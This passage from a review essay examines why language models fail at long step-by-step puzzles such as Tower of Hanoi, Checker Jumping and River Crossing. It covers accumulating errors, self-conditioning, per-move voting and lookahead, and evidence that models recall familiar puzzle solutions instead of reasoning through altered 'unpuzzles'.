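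If they are right, the addition result is evidence of unsystematic reasoning. It also suggests that accumulated noise would produce a smooth decline in accuracy, while a sudden drop may mean that the model has changed its method. Claude's decline between seven and eight disks looks more like a sudden drop, but two approximate scores are not enough to be sure.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, assume directly that the error rate rises with each step. Their model is

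ε(d) = ε₀ + kd,

where ε(d) is the error rate at step d, ε₀ is the starting rate and k is the increase per step. Adding up the error rates over m steps gives an upper limit on the chance of an error-free run:

P ≤ exp(−mε₀ − km(m + 1)/2).

The first term in the exponent represents the ordinary accumulation of errors. The second grows with the square of the run's length, so it matters more in longer runs.

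They tested twelve models on puzzles in which the solver must find a series of operations that turns one arrangement of items into another. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 operations, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. If the error rate per operation were constant, 78% at 10 operations would imply 47% at 30 and 29% at 50. The rising-rate formula, with ε₀ at 2% and k at 0.1%, gives 78% at 10 operations, 34% at 30 and 10% at 50.

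Guo and colleagues attribute the rise in error rate during a run to a limit of the transformer's design, which they say makes accuracy fall below 50% between 19 and 31 steps. Their curve fits the data, but the cause is less certain. The puzzles require search as well as execution, and finding a series of 30 operations is harder than finding a series of 10, so a model could do worse on longer puzzles even if its error rate stayed constant during a run. They measured only one part of the proposed mechanism, the spread of attention over more tokens, and it accounts for only about 11% of the increase they need to explain.

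### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's mistakes may also make its later steps less accurate. Sinha and colleagues studied this by giving each model a dictionary that assigned numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to execute the steps.

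The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which had to answer without thinking first. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for that many runs to contain a mistake.

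Accuracy slowly declined when models had to keep a running total, and it declined faster when they also had to look up each number. The individual operations did not cause the decline, because models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them.

Step accuracy here measures whether the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total is wrong, so an early mistake doesn't make later correct additions count as errors. Step accuracy still fell during a run, either because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes.

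To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with answers that were either all correct or contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect in this condition.

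Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in the largest models. The number of turns was the same each time, so length could not explain the fall. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a network trained to predict likely text tends to follow a series of wrong answers with another.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software removed the model's thinking from earlier turns, so it started each turn afresh. Hiding all but the most recent turns also helped models without thinking, but asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results.

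Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that correct earlier steps can help a model in a similar way. GPT-5.2 got one difficult move in Checker Jumping right only half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier and worked its way there.

Pushkin and Abbé also describe self-conditioning as Sinha and colleagues' explanation for the collapse in Apple's puzzles. This explanation is weak because self-conditioning begins only after a model has made an error, and Apple's simulator fails a run at the first illegal move. The only earlier mistakes that could contribute are those the simulator does not penalize, such as errors in the notes or legal moves in the wrong direction. Apple also mainly studied reasoning models, the kind in which the effect disappeared. However, the Qwen3 test altered only the answers from earlier turns, so it leaves open whether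 errors within a single long set of notes affect such models.

Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that the models Apple tested knew the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many steps. Apple's first-error data do not quite establish this, since they record only the first illegal move, and a solver can make legal moves for a long time without getting closer to the goal. A model that makes forty legal moves in a row can keep track of the disks, but it may not be following the right method.

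Self-conditioning may matter more for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In tests that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews, an unusual tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely when the previous step also had one. But nobody assigned the unusual calls at random, so a difficult task could have caused both. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing where to put errors in the histories they altered.

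### How far the threshold has moved

Reasoning models have become much better at long runs of simple steps since Apple's experiments. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that models could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. The standard model DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six steps when it had to answer directly.

| Reasoning model | Steps in one reply | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
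|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 19 |

The last column assumes a constant error rate. If GPT-5 were equally accurate on Tower of Hanoi moves, it would solve about 81% of puzzles with eleven disks, 43% with thirteen and 19% with fourteen. Its list is 18 times as long as Gemini's, but that corresponds to only about four more disks. With improvements of this kind, accuracy still collapses, but on larger puzzles.

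But accuracy on sums may not carry over to puzzles. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro should solve 62% of eight-disk puzzles, but it consistently failed at about that size when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked it for a few moves at a time. Sums are also easier to shorten than puzzles, because a network can in principle add many numbers in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where order matters. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, and thinking helped substantially, as it had with sums.

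Accuracy still collapses in more recent models, according to tests from 2026. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the puzzle.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives detailed results for GPT-5 on logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles per level. The table shows how many puzzles it solved at some of these levels.

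| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tents | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pattern | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Galaxies | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Solo | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

A score of zero in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%, but the same drop appears in several puzzles. In Galaxies, GPT-5's average output also fell from about 21,200 tokens on the easy level to 5,400 on the hard one, similar to the decline in thinking that Apple reported. In Keen, output kept rising, to about 40,000 tokens. These puzzles depend on deduction rather than long lists of known moves, so the failures need not come from accumulated slips.

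All of these OpenAI models came before GPT-5.5, the first model that Sébastien Bubeck said was free of the problem, so the results do not contradict his statement.

Models can complete longer chains of steps when they have help. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a function that turns data into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on the previous ones. A solver with 99% step accuracy would complete such a chain only 14% of the time. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by comparing several answers to each basic operation, so the result doesn't measure what a model can do unaided. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the model also sometimes lost count of the rounds. In that paper's own experiments, models wrote the count down, and no such errors were found.

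*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models released after GPT-5.5, but on a very different task. Models write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. In one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, both running in the coding tool Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high on 13-step chains as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI. Long chains are still harder for these models, but building a 3D scene requires far more than carrying out known steps, so the scores do not show how many disks either model could handle.

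## Giving the model the method and asking for one step at a time

A model may fail a long puzzle because it can't find the method or because it can't carry the method out. Researchers can separate these possibilities by putting the method in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple did this for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and accuracy collapsed at about the same sizes as before. They call this noteworthy because the model "only needs to execute the prescribed steps", which should take much less computation than working out a solution.

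### What Apple's prompts supplied

For Tower of Hanoi, the researchers added pseudocode for the recursive procedure to their usual prompt. The procedure moves each smaller pile by calling itself with the pegs in different roles.

The recursive algorithm determines every move, so no planning is needed. But anyone following it has to keep track of every unfinished call, including which pegs are the source, target and spare. This record is known as the call stack. At the first move of an eight-disk puzzle, eight calls are open at once. A computer maintains the stack automatically, while a language model has to write it down or work it out again from the moves so far.

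*Planning with Transformers* (2026) shows how much bookkeeping this takes. Its three-disk example begins with one instruction, to move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3. The model replaces it with three instructions: move two disks to peg 2, move disk 3 to peg 3, and move the two disks from peg 2 to peg 3. Each instruction includes a pointer to the next one. The run takes ten instructions for seven moves. Counted the same way, eight disks would take 382 instructions for 255 moves.

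Apple's description is therefore fair for Tower of Hanoi, although execution is more work than the phrase suggests. The result is also less surprising than it first appears, because the models had probably already learned the method, as Chan's tests showed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Repeating the algorithm in the prompt would not prevent mistakes in carrying it out, nor would it stop a model from cutting short a long list of moves. For this puzzle, the evidence supports Shojaee and colleagues' conclusion that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding a strategy.

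The pseudocode for Checker Jumping, by contrast, describes a search. It goes through the board from left to right, tries each legal move, and backs up when it gets stuck, so the solver still has to find the solution rather than just execute prescribed steps. With two checkers of each color, the procedure first slides a red checker into the gap and then slides the other red checker up behind it, which leaves no legal move. A model following the pseudocode has to back out of dead ends like this one, remember what it has already tried, and leave the failed attempts out of its answer.

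Shojaee and colleagues added the Checker Jumping runs in response to critics who thought the Tower of Hanoi algorithm was too familiar for a reminder to help. They argue that if the critics were right, supplying an algorithm for a less familiar puzzle should clearly help. But backtracking is a standard programming technique, and a description of it contains no information about how to solve this particular puzzle, so the critics would also have predicted little improvement.

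Checker Jumping does have a procedure that needs no search, and Pushkin and Abbé included it in their prompts. The solver considers each legal move and rejects it if it would leave one of these patterns around the gap:

- two red checkers immediately to the right
- two blue checkers immediately to the left
- a blue checker on the left and a red one on the right

The first two patterns are harmless if both checkers have already reached their final places, and the third is harmless if either has. Any move that passes this test leads to a solution, so the solver never has to back up. Apple's researchers did not try a rule like this, so we don't know whether one would have helped their models with four checkers of each color.

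Raju and Netrapalli gave their models a rule for Tower of Hanoi that avoids the call stack. To find which disk to move at step n, the model writes n in binary and finds the last 1. Step 6 is 110 in binary, and the last 1 is in the second place from the right, so disk 2 moves. Accuracy still fell as the researchers asked for more moves. It also fell on the task of choosing numbers from a list to get the largest total without choosing two neighbors, even though the prompt contained detailed pseudocode.

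The results fit the formula for accumulated errors, but the formula has adjustable parameters. Finding out which steps went wrong requires checking individual steps, because an accuracy curve cannot show this.

### One model call for each move

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin tested individual steps in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used atomic decomposition, running the puzzle as a chain of separate model calls that were each responsible for one move. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. A program passed only that move and position to the next call, so no call saw any earlier reasoning.

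The strategy was the non-recursive method, which alternates between moving disk 1 and making the only other legal move. If disk 1 always moves clockwise, the method works for any even number of disks, and the solver has to remember only the previous move. According to Meyerson and colleagues, it is also the strategy that language models most often suggest when not given one.

The researchers first measured how often various models got a single step wrong when they started from a correct position.

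| Model | Errors per step |
|---|---|
| o3-mini (low effort) | 0.18% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% |

Some of these error rates are high for such a short rule, and larger models were not always better. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, made about 18 times as many errors as GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not generate reasoning before its answer.

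The error rates stayed about level as the number of disks increased. By contrast, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write out whole solutions, it seems to have made nearly the same opening moves much less reliably with eight disks than with seven. The positions in larger puzzles may therefore be no harder in themselves, which makes sense because the rule for choosing each move depends only on the previous move and the top disk on each peg. The comparison is loose, though, because the models and prompts were different.

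Accuracy on whole puzzles can collapse even if the error rate per move stays constant. With an error on 0.22% of moves, GPT-4.1 mini would solve 57% of eight-disk puzzles and 11% of ten-disk puzzles. On a twenty-disk puzzle, it would make about 2,300 errors.

### Voting on each move

To catch these errors, Meyerson and colleagues collected several replies for each move and accepted an answer only when it was k votes ahead of every other answer. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The new series ends with the rival k ahead. It has k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones, so it is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so the chance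 of accepting the right answer is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, p is 0.9978. The table shows what the formula predicts for a puzzle with twenty disks.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of accepting a wrong move | Expected errors in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 455 | 2,307 | effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in 206,000 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 93 million | 0.01 | 99% |

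Meyerson and colleagues wanted at least a 95% chance of success, so they set k to 3. GPT-4.1 mini then solved the twenty-disk puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more votes on each move. Asking for several moves per call would be far more expensive. Replies would then have to match on every move to count as votes for the same answer, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

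The formula assumes that errors are independent. As an early check, the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 steps. At its usual error rate, it would make about 22 errors per run. If a few difficult positions had caused most of the errors, many steps would have gone wrong in both runs, but none did.

The full run did contain some difficult positions. The hardest, at step 10,241, took 18 votes. Disk 13 was alone on the middle peg, and the third peg held a tall pile with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the incorrect replies the researchers print, the model mistook disk 14 for the top of the pile and moved disk 13 onto it.

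These replies agreed on the move but placed disk 13 at opposite ends of the pile. The system counted them as different answers because it compared the new position as well as the move. This split the wrong votes and made it easier for the correct answer to get three votes ahead. When the researchers drew more replies, the correct answer's lead kept growing.

### Discarding long and badly formatted replies

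The system also discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in a thousand short replies was wrong, but the error rate rose to around one in ten for replies longer than about 700 tokens.

In one of the printed replies, for example, GPT-4.1 mini overlooked that disk 1 was lying on disk 2, so it counted three legal moves when, under the strategy, there should have been only one. It reread the rules, counted the same three moves again and continued until it reached a 2,048-token limit partway through writing an illegal answer. The reply became long because the model had already made a mistake, so the link between length and error does not show that more thinking causes mistakes.

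The evidence about formatting is less direct. Meyerson and colleagues report that in preliminary tests, badly formatted answers were more likely to come from confused reasoning, but they do not give a separate error rate for those answers. They compared a program that repaired formatting mistakes with a stricter one that rejected badly formatted answers, and counted the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong with each program.

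If errors were independent, the whole run should have had at most one or two such steps. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long replies, especially if it also repaired their formatting. The strict program reduced the number. Bad formatting therefore seems to be a warning sign for mistakes that recur at the same step, the kind voting handles worst.

### Hard steps that voting cannot fix

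Pushkin and Abbé found that voting works better for some puzzles than others. They gave models the strategy for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and compared three ways of working. In the first, the model wrote the whole solution in one reply. In the second, it wrote as many moves as it could, then continued from the resulting position with a fresh prompt. In the third, it used atomic decomposition.

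Making one move per call let models solve much larger puzzles than either alternative did, even though the researchers set o4-mini and GPT-5.2 to low reasoning effort for this method and high effort for the single reply. Fresh prompts alone did not produce the same result, so keeping the context short was not enough. Earlier work in the same reply seems to interfere with later steps. In another test, models did worse on a large Checker Jumping puzzle if they had to solve a two-checker version first.

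On Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was below 8% at every step, which is low enough for voting to correct. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but with twelve or more checkers of each color it got a few hard steps wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2's error rate had similar peaks with fifteen checkers of each color.

At a hard step, voting tends to confirm the mistake. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same error, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning with a required lead of three votes, and a 12% chance with a lead of five. Later calls can't correct the error because each one receives only the resulting position.

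In most of these errors, the model chose the right move but wrote the new board incorrectly. With thirteen checkers of each color, o4-mini tended to leave a red checker out of a long row of reds, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one to a long row of blues. At one of o4-mini's hardest steps, all 50 replies gave the correct move, but 33 showed one version of the new board and 17 showed another.

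Pushkin and Abbé also tested choosing the move and updating the board separately, taking a majority vote of 32 replies each time. Accuracy on the full step was close to accuracy on updating the board alone, which confirms that choosing the move was not the main problem. On Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, most errors came from choosing the wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers or the squares might prevent the copying errors, but they have not tested this.

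Such errors probably do not explain why the models Apple tested failed at Checker Jumping. Those models already failed with four checkers of each color, when the rows are short, and their answers did not have to include the board after each move.

The hard steps also differed between models. For the thirteen-checker puzzle, Pushkin and Abbé recorded what share of each model's errors fell on each step. These shares differed more between models than between separate sets of runs by the same model, so the puzzle alone doesn't determine which steps are hard. Models that fail at different steps could in principle correct one another, although the researchers did not try this.

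### Looking several moves ahead

When the model is uncertain, Pushkin and Abbé's solution is to let it work through a few moves at a time. Their system first collects eight one-move replies and accepts the answer if all of them agree. Otherwise, it asks the model to write out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the two or three positions before it. Each attempt counts as a vote on the disputed step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes.

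The table shows the share of Checker Jumping puzzles that each method solved.

| Model | Checkers of each color | One move per call | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

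With voting alone, o4-mini most of the time solved the puzzle with eleven checkers of each color, which takes 143 moves. Adding lookahead extended this to thirteen of each color, which takes 195 moves.

Pushkin and Abbé think lookahead works because a mistake leads to contradictions in later moves, which the model can notice and correct. But GPT-5.2's results on its hardest step suggest that starting earlier matters more. Eight-move attempts that began at that step were right only 50% of the time, even though the model was looking ahead. Those that began one move earlier were right 74% of the time, and when the model started two moves earlier, it always got the step right. If GPT-5.2 wrote the first board correctly, it nearly always wrote the following ones correctly too.

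The system can still miss a hard step, because it looks ahead only when the first eight replies disagree. If a model makes the same mistake 80% of the time, all eight replies will agree on the wrong answer about one time in six.

With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every puzzle with fourteen or sixteen checkers of each color, but only 20% of those with thirteen and none with fifteen, although the same strategy works for all four sizes. This resembles a gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought would be bizarre in a mind that had grasped a general rule. The model probably had trouble copying long rows of identical symbols rather than trouble with the strategy. But keeping an accurate record of the board is part of carrying out the procedure, and GPT-5.2 could do it only at some sizes.

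### Random slips and repeated mistakes

If a model's errors fall on different steps each time, it is probably following a sound procedure and making occasional slips. GPT-4.1 mini's performance on Tower of Hanoi mostly fits this pattern. The twenty-disk solution passes through more than a million different positions, far too many for the model to have plausibly memorized, yet the model applied the rule correctly nearly every time. Voting removed the remaining errors because they seldom recurred at the same step.

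Errors that recur at the same positions suggest that the model's procedure is faulty. The model may be doing something that matches the rule's result in most positions but differs in a few. Taking more votes then only makes it clearer which answer the model gives most often. The fault can be confined to one part of the procedure, as when o4-mini and GPT-5.2 chose the right move but miscopied the board.

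The two patterns can also occur together. At step 10,241, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly misread the same pile, although it almost never made such a mistake elsewhere. A model with high average accuracy can therefore still be unreliable at a few positions, and in a long puzzle one such position is enough to ruin the solution.

None of these puzzle runs shows that a model could have found the method on its own. When models made one move per call, people had written the strategy, decided what counted as a step and chosen what information to pass on. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the million-step result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and leaves planning to future work.

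In a separate experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues gave the model more responsibility. GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split each problem into two simpler ones, and votes from further calls decided between the proposals and between the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The researchers had still designed the process of splitting problems in two and recombining the results, and they limited it to five levels.

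## Whether models recall familiar solutions instead of applying a procedure

Reasoning models may have no general procedure for these puzzles and may instead reproduce solution patterns from their training data. They would then do well on small puzzles, because people write about those, and their accuracy would collapse once puzzles were too large to have familiar solutions. If so, the collapse occurs because models lack a general procedure, rather than because they apply one unreliably.

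### What counts as recall

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization as reproducing a previously seen sequence of tokens almost exactly. This typically works only if the wording changes very little. The hypothesis is more plausible if models can adapt what they remember. A model would learn the typical structure of a solution, match it to the prompt and fill in the details. It could then solve small puzzles it had never seen in exactly that form, but would fail when no structure it remembered fit.

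The recall hypothesis can't include a pattern that works for any number of disks, because such a pattern would be a procedure. How a model responds to changes in a problem shows whether it is recalling a solution or applying a procedure. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes the difference for mathematics problems. If a small edit changes the meaning of a question, a model that relies on memory will tend to keep the old answer, while a model that reasons should change it. A model that reasons should also still be right when a paraphrase preserves the meaning, but one that relies on memory may fail.

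### Why Tower of Hanoi went better than River Crossing

Claude made about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing is less common on the web, but they don't count examples of it. Their explanation also doesn't fit well with the three-pair puzzle, which, with a two-person boat, is the classic jealous husbands problem with agents and actors in place of husbands and wives. A model that recalled popular solutions should have had an 11-trip solution to copy, unless the new story made the resemblance hard to detect.

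Opus and Lawsen argue that models can make more than 100 Tower of Hanoi moves but struggle with shorter planning problems because the puzzles differ in the number of choices at each move. They count one choice per move in Tower of Hanoi, and a number that grows with the square of N in Blocks World. They don't discuss River Crossing in this comparison, but the argument applies there too. With three pairs, there are 21 ways to load the boat for the first trip, and only nine are safe.

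However, the rules of Tower of Hanoi allow three moves from almost every position, so only a solver who already knows the method has a single choice. The explanation therefore depends on the models knowing the method, which is the point in dispute.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the number of choices matters mainly for large puzzles, and that finding an 11-move River Crossing solution takes vastly less search than finding a 255-move Tower of Hanoi solution. A simple count of positions, including unsafe ones, gives 128 for River Crossing with three pairs and 6,561 for Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. But a solver who knows the Tower of Hanoi method doesn't search, so the reply doesn't answer the objection. Shojaee and colleagues also concede that nobody can easily say which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing its training data.

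The two explanations are compatible. Many textbooks and websites explain the general method for Tower of Hanoi, but for River Crossing they mostly give solutions to particular cases. A model could therefore have learned a method for Tower of Hanoi and, at best, a few answers for River Crossing.

A comparison within Tower of Hanoi is more useful. The positions of the first errors suggest that the models made nearly the same opening moves less reliably with eight disks than with seven. A model that used one procedure at every size should not have become worse at moves it could already make. A model that recalled a solution for the number of disks in the prompt might have, because it could recall different text for "eight disks", or none. But a model that stopped working through the steps because the list was long would also make these early mistakes.

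### Multiplication and school mathematics

Researchers suspected language models of pattern matching before reasoning models existed. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on problems that combine many small steps, such as multiplication and logic-grid puzzles. According to *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), they showed that models can score high on such tasks by matching patterns, an approach that fails when the problems change systematically. Opus and Lawsen cite the same work for a second explanation, that small errors make a long answer almost certain to fail.

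In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh, later a lead author of Apple's puzzle paper, and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered GSM8K school mathematics problems. Models' accuracy fell both when the researchers changed the numbers and when they added irrelevant information, according to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025).

A small drop of this kind is weak evidence of recall. If a model solves 90% of problems on average, its scores on two equally hard sets of 100 will differ by more than four percentage points about a third of the time. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which would lower the score of a model that uses the right method but makes occasional slips. Adding an irrelevant sentence also tests whether the model can ignore a distraction.

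### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Princeton University, avoided this difficulty by making the altered problems easier. They changed a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles".

One original puzzle involves 100 closed lockers and 100 people. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third opens every third one if it is closed and closes it if it is open, and so on, which leaves ten lockers open. In the unpuzzle, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. Google's Gemini answered ten to both.

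Human graders checked the answers of ten models. Every model did worse on the easy versions.

| Model | Original puzzles solved | Unpuzzles solved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
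| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (no thinking) | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |

The wrong answers are more informative than the scores because graders found that most of them contained assumptions or reasoning steps from the original puzzle. OpenAI's o1 got 39 unpuzzles wrong, and 32 of those solutions contained such material, including 22 that were nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 wrong, and 30 of those solutions contained material from the original. Random slips on a question that takes almost no steps would produce assorted mistakes rather than the solution to a different problem.

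Recalled material can also lead to a right answer. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. They can never all become the same color, because that would require two colors whose numbers differ by a multiple of three. No two colors start that way, and each meeting changes the difference between any two by zero or three. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, which turns them all maroon. o1 answered this version without mentioning the pairing. It went through the remainders from the original proof, found that they didn't rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible.

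Malek and colleagues told the people who wrote the unpuzzles to check that large models still gave the original solution or answer, and to try another edit if the models didn't. Because this selected for the errors that the graders later counted, the scores don't measure how often models fail on trivial questions in general.

### The same questions in a new setting

Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic but different wording. The chameleons, for example, became fans of three football clubs. All nine models they tested did better on the rewritten versions. New wording would not have helped if the models had failed the originals because they could not do the reasoning.

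| Model | Original puzzles | Unpuzzles | Unpuzzles in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (no thinking) | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

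This result counts against the idea that models only recall solutions. If they could solve problems only by matching them to familiar text, removing that text should have made them perform worse. Instead, it seems to have removed something that interfered with reasoning they could already do.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The researchers had o1 and a Gemini Flash model write the new versions, and kept a version only if the model that wrote it also answered it correctly. They had chosen the original unpuzzles because models failed them. Both choices biased the comparison in favor of the new versions. Even so, o1 got 41% of the rewritten questions wrong. Either the underlying structure was enough to make the models recall the old solution, or they have some trouble with easy questions that is unrelated to famous puzzles.

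Another of their experiments changed only the names of the symbols in a logical formula, using single letters, words from film descriptions or random strings of 20 characters. Models had to pick the formula's negation from four options. The table shows accuracy on the most deeply nested formulas.

| Model | Letters | Film words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 75% | 80% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 82% | 68% |
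| o3 | 88% | 88% | 62% |

Malek and colleagues attribute the lower scores on random strings to poor generalization beyond the training data. But replacing letters with ordinary words did not lower these three models' scores. Random strings also split into several tokens and are hard to copy, as the researchers point out. Given margins of error of 11 to 16 percentage points, the results are consistent with a model that can follow a rule when the names change but sometimes miscopies long names.

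### Phantom recall

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, with details changed so that the familiar answer no longer applied. They call it "phantom recall" when a model gives the familiar solution anyway. They report that the models had near-perfect accuracy on the original puzzles and say that humans did better than the models on the variants, but they give no scores for the original puzzles or the human solvers.

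OpenAI's o3 solved 60% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. The five open models solved between 22% (Mistral) and 50% (Qwen).

In one classic riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed assassins and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three years. He should choose the lions because they would have starved to death. A variant changes three years to three days. GPT, Gemini and Claude still chose the lions and explained that they would be dead or too weak to attack. Reasoning about the lions from scratch would be unlikely to lead to this answer.

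However, some answers in the key are questionable. It gives the fire as the safest choice because the variant describes the room as "full of fireplace of raging fires", but that answer is far from obvious. In another variant, three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and according to the key, they can't collide. One model explained that it took this to mean that each ant picks a random direction, as in the original puzzle. The model may have recalled the original or sensibly corrected a strange sentence. The scores therefore probably overstate how often the models failed to reason.

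Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also conclude that phantom recall and needless elaboration dominate the errors. But they sort reasoning errors into categories such as unsupported assumptions and failures to eliminate an option, none of which is specific to recalled solutions. The unpuzzle counts are better evidence for the same claim.

Two of their results suggest that models can partly overcome the tendency to recall familiar solutions. A prompt that told models to reread the question, check their work and avoid memorized solutions raised the open models' accuracy by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, although this result doesn't show which instruction helped. The reasoning model o3 also solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved.

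### Newer models

Later models generally did better on the unpuzzles. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on real riddles and on look-alikes that contain no trick. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97% of the riddles correctly but only 48% of the look-alikes. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 98% of the riddles and 91% of the look-alikes.

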